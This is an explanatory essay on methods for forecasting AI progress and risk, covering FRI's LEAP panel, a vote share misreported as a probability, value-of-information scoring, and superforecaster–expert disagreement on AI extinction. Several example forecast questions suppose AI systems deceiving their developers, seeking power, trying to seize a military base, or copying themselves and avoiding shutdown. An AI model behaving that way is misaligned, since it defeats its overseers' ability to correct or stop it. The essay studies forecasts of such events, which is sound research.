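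With three scenarios, disagreement on the panel tends to pull the best answers closer together. The table shows a forecaster who gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%.

| If progress is | Chance | Votes for slow | Votes for moderate | Votes for rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Rapid | 20% | 5% | 25% | 70% |
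| **Best answer** | | **32%** | **42.5%** | **25.5%** |

All three quantities are the same if the panel is certain to be unanimous and right. Yarrow Bouchard, in the discussion of *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The result will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard concluded that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%, and someone who gives it 49% should answer 0%. That would be right if the penalty were the absolute difference between the answer and the result, but under squared error the best answers are 51% and 49%, which are the probabilities the organiser wants. An eruption can be confirmed without a vote. Votes are useful for questions on which experts may still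 disagree afterwards, and the three quantities differ on those questions.

### How a vote share was reported as a probability

When FRI published the first LEAP report on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote in a summary that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the world most closely resembling the rapid scenario. But the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario. The summary also described the question as whether the average panellist would choose each scenario, which differs from both.

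Bouchard first objected to the content of the scenarios, then added on 14 November that the report presented predicted vote shares as probabilities. Six days later, Bouchard explained why this was a separate problem. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, that does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election. In a simple two-way race, his chance of getting the most votes would be about 95% if the prediction's standard error were 3 percentage points, and about 69% if it were 10 points.

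Bouchard also argued that someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should give the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. This isn't quite right under squared error, because the answer also depends on what each person expects if the share is not 30%. If both think it would then be 60%, the first should answer about 45% and the second about 30%. But Bouchard was right that nobody can work out a person's probability from a predicted vote share alone. An answer of 23% is consistent with very different beliefs:

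| Expected votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected votes for "rapid" if it is not | Belief in rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

Connacher Murphy at first told Bouchard that FRI could present the results as probabilities if it added the words "best matching". FRI later changed its mind, and by 2 December it had corrected the report and its online announcement, which now give 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits titotal, another contributor to the forum where they discussed the survey, with persuading FRI.

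The 23% is a predicted vote share, which is the probability that a panellist picked at random in December 2030 will choose that scenario. FRI could have accurately reported it as that probability, but it is not what most readers want to know.

The correction also can't change how people understood the question when they answered it. David Mathers, a forecaster in the survey, had thought it asked for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes. In the discussion with Bouchard, Mathers called this "decent evidence that the question is too confusing to be useful". Others may have made the same mistake or given their own probability of rapid progress. The forecaster with the panel of 57 could honestly have answered 23% or 37%, depending on how they read the question, and FRI's average may mix both kinds of answer. Murphy and colleagues left another LEAP question, about AI tutoring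 in schools, out of their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

The error affects the scenario question, one of 18 in LEAP's first three rounds, and most of the others depend on public data. But the scenario question comes closest to measuring how fast experts expect AI to progress overall, so people are especially likely to quote it.

### FRI's defence and a possible repair

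Replying to Bouchard, Murphy defends the design mainly on the grounds that it lets FRI reward accuracy. If people only gave the probability that progress will be rapid, FRI could not score them without first deciding which scenario had come true. Murphy accepts that some people find the method unintuitive and that others consider incentives less important. It also makes sense to ask forecasters about their colleagues, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens may still be able to predict how everyone else will vote.

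A single answer can't separate that person's view of AI from their view of the panel, however. Someone may predict many votes for "rapid" because they expect rapid progress, or because they expect the panel to exaggerate it. To tell these apart, the organiser could ask for three things:

1. your own probability for each scenario;
2. the probability that each scenario will get the most votes;
3. the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and if it were not.

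FRI could score the second answer after the vote. It could not pay for accuracy on the first, just as it could not for participants' own long-run probabilities in the XPT. The third is hard to score because someone would have to decide whether progress really was rapid, a judgment the panel's vote was meant to avoid.

The third answer would still help catch misunderstandings. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 86% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 23% if it doesn't, should predict a vote share of 37%. If they write 23% instead, the survey could prompt them to check that they understood the question.

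More questions would make the surveys longer. FRI aims for 30 to 40 minutes, but the median expert already spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. If there is room for only two questions, the first two are probably best, because one elicits the belief readers want to know and FRI can score the answers to the other.

### Asking whether most of the panel will agree

LEAP used a clearer form of question in its survey of April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. Because the answers are probabilities, FRI can use an ordinary Brier score if the question ever resolves. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters.

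The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote in FRI's summary gives a stricter definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Voters will need to know which definition applies.)

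The panel also forecast when a majority would agree, assuming that this happens before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. A heading in FRI's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI itself, which leaves out both the vote and the assumption that a majority agrees this century. Given the 80% chance that a majority agrees by 2100, the chance of this happening by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from people who may have given quite different pairs of answers.

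A majority vote can also be wrong. The panel might take years to recognise AGI, or it might agree too early during a wave of excitement. The long period makes a false Yes more likely, because a single mistaken vote would be enough. If FRI held a vote every year from 2026 to 2099, and each had an independent 1% chance of a mistaken majority, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁴, or 52%. The real risk is probably much lower because many of the same people would vote in consecutive years, so their mistakes would not be independent. FRI could reduce it further by requiring a majority in two votes several years apart.

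The 80% also leaves out futures in which AGI kills everyone before the panel can vote, although a forecaster's own probability of AGI would include those futures.

A few votes can also decide the outcome under a majority rule. If support rises from 49% to 51%, the answer changes from No to Yes, while a question about vote share changes by only two percentage points. The majority question is still easier to understand, and when a large majority of the panel is likely to be right, a forecast of the vote will be close to the probability of the event.

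### Who will be voting, and by what standard

Forecasters also have to predict who will be on the panel. The rules they were given for the 2030 vote, which Murphy and colleagues reproduce, describe the panel as 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy experts. If the panel changes significantly or is unavailable, FRI will recruit a new one in those proportions. But of the 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys, about 22% were computer scientists, 20% economists, 22% from industry and 35% policy experts. FRI weights each group at 25% in its published averages, but the rules for the vote do not mention weights.

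Suppose 70% of the computer scientists, 20% of the economists, 50% of the people from industry and 40% of the policy experts choose "rapid" in 2030. "Rapid" would get 51.5% of the vote with the proportions in the rules, but 45% with either of the other two sets of proportions. The real difference may be smaller, because Murphy and colleagues found few clear differences between the groups' forecasts. People leaving the panel may also change its opinions without changing its mix of professions. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds.

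Panellists may have reasons to vote against their beliefs. Those who forecast slow progress in 2025 will be judging whether they were right, and some may prefer not to admit a mistake. One vote among 339 changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points, so panellists have little financial reason to vote dishonestly, but a bias shared by many of them could change the result. FRI plans to encourage honesty with a method that scores panellists against each other's answers. If it chooses a poor method, panellists could score best by voting with the expected majority, and the vote would then exaggerate how much they agree.

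Even an honest panel with the same members could change its standards, because people get used to new technology. AI that would have amazed them in 2025 may seem ordinary by 2030. FRI's definitions limit this by comparing AI with the cost and quality of professional work in 2025. That should work fairly well in 2030, when most voters will remember 2025, but by 2060 many voters will never have worked with the 2025 professionals they are supposed to compare AI with.

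FRI could measure the change by asking the panel every year which scenario best matches the same detailed description of AI in 2025. If the answers shift from "slow" towards something below it, the panel's standards have risen, and readers of the 2030 vote could take that into account.

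## Using nearer and conditional questions as evidence about the far future

Nobody can score a forecast about extinction by 2100 in time to use the result, but forecasters can revise it when a related question resolves sooner. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. They also see a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will deceive its developers and cause a costly accident, and they would raise their extinction forecast to 9% if that happened. Those three numbers determine what they should believe if there is no such accident, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average 3%:

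(0.03 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.8 = 1.5%.

The forecaster will end up at 9% or 1.5%, but cannot expect to move up or down on average. Anyone who does expect that should change their forecast today.

### The value of information

In this example the forecast will move by an average of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1.5, or 2.4 percentage points. That figure is easy to understand, but it treats a move from 1% to 2% the same as a move from 50% to 51%. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use a measure called value of information (VOI), which is the improvement a forecaster expects in their logarithmic score on the far question from learning the near answer. If c is the chance of a Yes, p the far forecast today, p₁ the forecast after a Yes and p₀ the forecast after a No, then

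VOI = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p),

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here D is 0.0408 after a Yes and 0.0047 after a No, so the VOI is 0.0119 nats.

The most valuable question possible would settle the far question completely. It would be worth −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), or 0.135 nats for a forecast of 3%. Dividing 0.0119 by 0.135 gives 8.9%, the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the accident question would remove on average. The same forecaster might give these answers about three possible questions:

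| Near event | Chance | Extinction forecast if it happens | If it does not | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system tries to seize a military base | 0.5% | 60% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| An AI system deceives its developers and causes a costly accident | 20% | 9% | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| AI investment doubles | 50% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

The attack would raise the forecast twentyfold, but asking about it is less useful than asking about the accident because the answer will almost certainly be No. All of these values depend on the forecaster's own probabilities, so they show what would change that person's mind but not whether the change would be justified.

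The answer to a near question can also narrow or widen a disagreement between two forecasters. METR (2025) worked with FRI on a pilot in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The median estimates were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. If AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. High scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks would have given both groups little new information, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

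METR concluded that the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but this is true only if AI succeeds at them. If the experts and superforecasters both gave success a 30% chance, a failure would leave the experts' forecast near 20% but lower the superforecasters' to about 4%, widening the gap from 12 percentage points to 16.

### FRI's conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI tried to find informative near-term questions systematically. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. They chose the best one, revised their extinction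 forecast as if it had happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result was a conditional tree, a chain of events with the forecast after each. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

FRI found most of the experts through recommendations from its funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10%. FRI's staff turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions with definite rules. One expert had imagined AI depriving many people of control over their own lives. The resulting question resolves Yes if any of five things happens by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

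Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of AI risk rated the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. FRI then chose a short list for a survey that allowed 20 minutes per question. The same superforecasters answered every question, and 11 experts who were worried about AI answered three or six each. The superforecasters' average forecast of extinction from AI was 0.25%, and the experts' was 17%. The table gives the average share of maximum VOI for some of the highest-scoring questions.

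| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, travel, the internet, housing or work | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
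| By 2030, specialists think that pathogens able to cause extinction will be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, experts think AI is very hard to align with human goals, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The experts' two highest-scoring questions do not resolve until 2070, so they are of little use to anyone deciding what to do about AI now. Questions close to the final outcome tend to be informative, but that closeness also means they resolve late.

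With so few people, one answer can decide a ranking. The second question in the table scored 3.6% mostly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's answers gave the question a value of 25% of the maximum, while the other seven people's answers gave it an average value of about 0.5%. Three of those seven would not have changed their forecasts at all, and one would have lowered theirs.

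Forecasters may be right to lower their probability of a later catastrophe after a frightening but limited accident, because the accident could prompt governments to act. Some of LEAP's panellists reasoned this way in 2026, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The top question avoids this problem by requiring that the response fail. Such an accident may well happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters who want to learn from such an event should decide beforehand which responses to it would reassure them.

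Seven of the superforecasters also considered every combination of the first four events in the table. If all four happened, they would on average multiply their extinction forecast by 10.7. Their average forecast had by then risen to 0.94%, because two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs since the main survey. Multiplying that average by 10.7 gives about 10%, still well below the worried experts' initial 17%. The two may have raised their forecasts because of news about AI or because of the exercise itself, since imagining scenarios in detail tends to raise people's probabilities.

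### Comparison with questions on forecasting platforms

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction-market site. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving around 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.10). Actual harm also accounted for about 20% of the topic labels that FRI assigned to the interview questions, compared with 7% for the platforms' questions.

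Part of the advantage comes from selection. FRI chose most of its questions because they had done well in the first round, often with the same eight superforecasters, but it chose the platform questions for their popularity. FRI picked two of its 13 questions at random from the bottom half of the first round, and these averaged 0.14% of maximum VOI, close to the platform questions' 0.12%. Leaving out the one extreme answer would also reduce the ninefold ratio for 2030 to roughly six.

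However, the first round filtered questions poorly. It eliminated the question about a million deaths, which got the highest score of all after FRI added it back. Interviews seem to produce some unusually informative questions, but a minute's thought is not enough to recognise them. The process was expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

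### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked a larger panel for conditional forecasts of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists gave forecasts for two of LEAP's scenarios for 2030, slow progress and rapid progress. The unconditional medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

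| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Unconditional | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 37.5% |

The last column is a coherence check. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the unconditional forecast U would be an average of the slow forecast S and the rapid forecast R, weighted by their chances. The chance of rapid progress would then be

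(U − S) / (R − S).

For 2050, that is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%. Every row concerns the same event, rapid progress by 2030, so all three answers should match. The first two do, but the third is higher. Rounding could explain the difference, because an unconditional forecast of 4% for 2100 would also give 25%.

The check is weak because the table contains medians. Three experts can each be perfectly consistent while their medians imply something that none of them believes:

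| | Slow | Rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |
| Expert 3 | 2% | 5% | 80% | 4.4% |
| **Median** | **1%** | **5%** | **50%** | **4.4%** |

Applied to the medians, the formula gives rapid progress an 85% chance, higher than any of the three experts does.

LEAP's moderate scenario is also missing. If a catastrophe is at least as likely under moderate progress as under slow progress, the formula gives only an upper limit on the chance of rapid progress. The panel's 2025 averages were 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid progress, though these were predicted vote shares and so are only a rough substitute for probabilities. With these weights, the unconditional forecasts would fit the conditional ones if the risk of catastrophe under moderate progress were 0.10% by 2030, 1.2%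 by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. All three figures lie between the forecasts for slow and rapid progress, so the table gives no good reason to call the panel inconsistent.

A better check would compare each person's own answers. FRI did this in the conditional trees survey, where software prompted people to revise their answers if the probability they gave to both the near event and extinction happening was higher than the probability they gave to extinction. Forecasters often made this mistake at first, which suggests conditional forecasts are hard to give.

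If we take LEAP's medians for 2050 at face value and give rapid progress a 25% chance, learning in 2030 whether progress had been rapid would remove only about 6.5% of the uncertainty about a catastrophe by 2050. That is close to the superforecasters' score for the best conditional trees question.

Earlier clues are weaker evidence about the far future, because information is lost at each step between the clue and the outcome. For example, LEAP's experts expect Americans to report $31 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and $25 billion if it is slow. Suppose losses above $28 billion are 60% likely if progress is rapid and 40% likely otherwise. Losses that high would then raise the probability of rapid progress from 25% to 33%, but the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 only from 2% to 2.3%.

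### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

The rapid forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are five times the slow ones, but slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by 80%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the US economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helped them win, even if their victory did no economic harm.

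Regulation could have a similar role for AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments regulate AI loosely rather than strictly. Rapid progress has a 40% chance under loose rules and a 10% chance under strict ones. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% under loose rules and 1% under strict ones, however fast AI improves. A forecaster who knew all this would correctly put the risk at 8.2% if progress is rapid and 4.6% if it isn't, even though slowing AI down would not by itself reduce the risk.

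LEAP's panellists reasoned that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, so they probably think some of the fivefold difference is causal, but their answers don't show how much. Early warning doesn't require a causal link. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm without causing one, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require their near events to cause extinction. An official deciding whether to slow AI down does need to know the causal effect.

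Asking for separate forecasts under loose and strict rules is one way to get closer to a causal estimate. In the example, the speed of progress would then make no difference. Controlling for ten yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. Alexander reports that FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study how well AI systems make causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

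### When a question misses the event it was meant to catch

LEAP's survey also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

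The order did not count because the question covered only restrictions on a release, and Anthropic had released the models that Tuesday, three days before the order (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The rule is clear and FRI applied it correctly. But anyone who would have treated a Yes as a sign that governments will act against dangerous AI should treat the order as most of the same evidence, and revise their forecast about the far future without waiting for the question to resolve.

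Missed cases like this make a question less informative. If the accident question from the first example catches only half of the accidents that matter, its value drops from 8.9% of the maximum to 3.6%, partly because a No is no longer very reassuring. False alarms are possible too. FRI's question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life could resolve Yes if an AI filter blocked some lawful websites for a tenth of a country's population for three months, even if officials had ordered the filter and could switch it off.

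### Whether accuracy lasts over decades

All of this assumes that people's far forecasts contain some information. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence of this in past forecasts of ten years or more and found little to learn from. Many were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Some were precise enough, such as a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, but forecasters seldom said how confident they were. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make.

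Tetlock's early research on political experts avoided most of these problems and included questions about events up to 25 years ahead. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Tetlock and three co-authors reported on the longer ones in 2023. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary, experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates even over 25 years on at least some types of question, but they were much less accurate over 25 years than over two years or less. This is encouraging for forecasts about 2050. It is weaker evidence for forecasts about 2100, which is three times as far away, and human extinction has no base rate to start from.

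In AI, even forecasts for the same year can go out of date quickly. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters about the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result until then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

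The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. At the pace implied by their forecast for 2026, AI would reach that level in autumn 2027, so they apparently expected progress to slow sharply. A result that arrives more than seven months early should bring the 2030 date forward, unless they had a good reason to expect that slowdown.

Researchers can check whether people revise their forecasts in this way. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to their participants once the 2030 questions resolve and asking again about extinction by 2100. If AI has shut many people out of ordinary life by then, the superforecaster who expected to raise their forecast from 0.1% to 10% should give a probability near 10%. If they still say 0.1%, their conditional forecast poorly predicted their own later belief.

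## How far superforecasters and domain experts disagree about AI

In the XPT, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. Participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, meaning that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
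|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

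The rows on AI come from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts, while the first two rows cover experts in every field. Some accounts of the XPT mix up its figures. Hadshar swaps the number of superforecasters (89) with the number of experts (80). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls 6% and 1% as the forecasts for extinction from AI, but those were the forecasts for extinction from any cause.

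The gap between superforecasters and domain experts on extinction from AI grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100, while the ratio between their forecasts shrinks from 200 to 8. The choice of measure also affects how unusual AI looks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But a reader commenting on the institute's announcement notes that experts gave extinction from nuclear war a 0.55% chance and superforecasters gave it 0.074%. That ratio of 7.4 is close to the one for AI, so part of the disagreement may not be specific to AI.

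The groups' priorities were much closer than their probabilities. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. A third question asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody yet spent anything on these risks. AI again received the largest share, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear risk.

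### A second attempt, on AI alone

Four months of argument in the XPT had barely changed anyone's forecasts, so FRI tried a more intensive format, adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023. In this format, opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

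The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each summarised the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which FRI defines as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

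| | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean moved further from the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments explain little of even this small convergence.

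Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for the other side's view, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one important omission. The sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

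### Why nearer questions explained so little

If the two sides disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things by 2030, events by 2030 should bring their forecasts closer together. Participants and staff suggested about 250 questions whose answers might do this. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each concerned participant with each sceptic and calculated how much the answer should narrow the gap between them. For the median pair, the gap would fall on average from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a drop of about 5%.

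An invented pair shows why the effect is so small. The concerned person's forecast is 25%. They give the METR finding a 25% chance, and would move to 31% if it came and 23% if it did not. The sceptic's forecast is 0.1%. They give the finding a 1% chance, and would move to 1% or 0.09%. If we use the average of their two probabilities for the finding, 13%, the expected gap is

0.13 × (31 − 1) + 0.87 × (23 − 0.09) = 23.8 percentage points,

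compared with 24.9 today. The improvement of 1.1 points equals half the difference between their probabilities for the finding, multiplied by the sum of the two swings in their forecasts:

½ × (0.25 − 0.01) × (8 + 0.91) = 1.1.

If the two sides agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap between them would not change, because neither side expects its own forecast to move on average. So a question can close much of the gap only if the two sides disagree strongly about what will happen by 2030 and would change their minds a lot once they found out. The sceptics could not expect to change their minds much, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%.

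The median person on each side would not have changed their forecast after learning the answers to several popular questions, including whether the US economy had grown by 4% a year and whether the US government had required tests of AI systems before release.

For each side, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The median sceptic would move to 1% if the XPT's superforecasters raised their median for extinction from AI to at least 5%. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, halved their estimates. The median sceptic would not change their estimate in response to those researchers, but the concerned group would rise to 28% if the superforecasters became more worried.

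Rosenberg and colleagues think people would follow their peers mainly because trusted peers would have learned something, rather than out of conformity, but they could not test this. Either way, evidence that persuades one group may not influence the other. If experts chosen by their own side agreed that someone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

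### Longer periods and broader harms

The two sides disagreed about much more than whether AI could kill the last few people in remote places. When FRI asked for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figure was roughly ten times their forecast for existential catastrophe, possibly in part because they thought people in remote places would be hard to kill.

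The two sides' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, a 50% fall in population caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. Both sides also expected AI to surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The concerned group's median probability for this was 88%, and the sceptics' was 90%.

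The sceptics may have been slightly more worried than the concerned group about the centuries after 2100. If the concerned group puts the risk of disaster at 20% by 2100 and 40% over the whole thousand years, its implied chance of a disaster after 2100, given none before then, is (40 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 25%. If the sceptics' 30% is spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points fall before 2100, and the same calculation gives 28%. These figures are rough because they combine medians and different definitions of disaster.

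Karger concludes that both sides are concerned about AI but disagree strongly about when the danger will come. This is probably partly right, but the survey may have exaggerated the agreement. It listed several bad outcomes separately, which tends to raise the total probability people give, and a sceptic who expects misery but not extinction could give a total of 30% without sharing the other side's main fear. Some sceptics did find their own low forecasts alarming. One thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

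### Whether worried people choose the field

Many critics attribute the experts' higher forecasts to selection, because people who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a strong reason to study the danger, while people who think the idea is silly work on something else. Far more of the XPT's experts than of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and the concerned group in 2023 came largely through the effective altruism network.

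Experts recruited in other ways give lower figures. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median of 5% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for a catastrophe on the same scale. That is still more than double the superforecasters' 2.13%, although four years of AI progress separate the two surveys. The AI Impacts survey, whose invitation did not mention risk, also found a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Selection therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the gap between experts and superforecasters.

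The XPT's AI experts also disagreed among themselves about the risk. FRI ranked participants by how well they predicted other people's forecasts. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave a median probability of 0.24% to extinction from AI by 2100, lower than the median for all superforecasters. Five people are too few to show much, but their forecasts suggest that expertise in AI does not by itself lead to high estimates.

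Selection also doesn't show which group is right. Seismologists who move away from a fault because they fear an earthquake are a selected group too, but their fear may be well founded. Superforecasters were themselves selected for their accuracy on questions that stayed open for an average of 214 days, and predicting little change is often correct over such a short period.

### Base rates and the burden of proof

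The sceptics started from the historical record, in which no technology has wiped out humanity, and thought AI could do so only if many unlikely things happened in a short time. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents when humans spread across the world, and expected people to be in a similar position once AI became much more capable than them.

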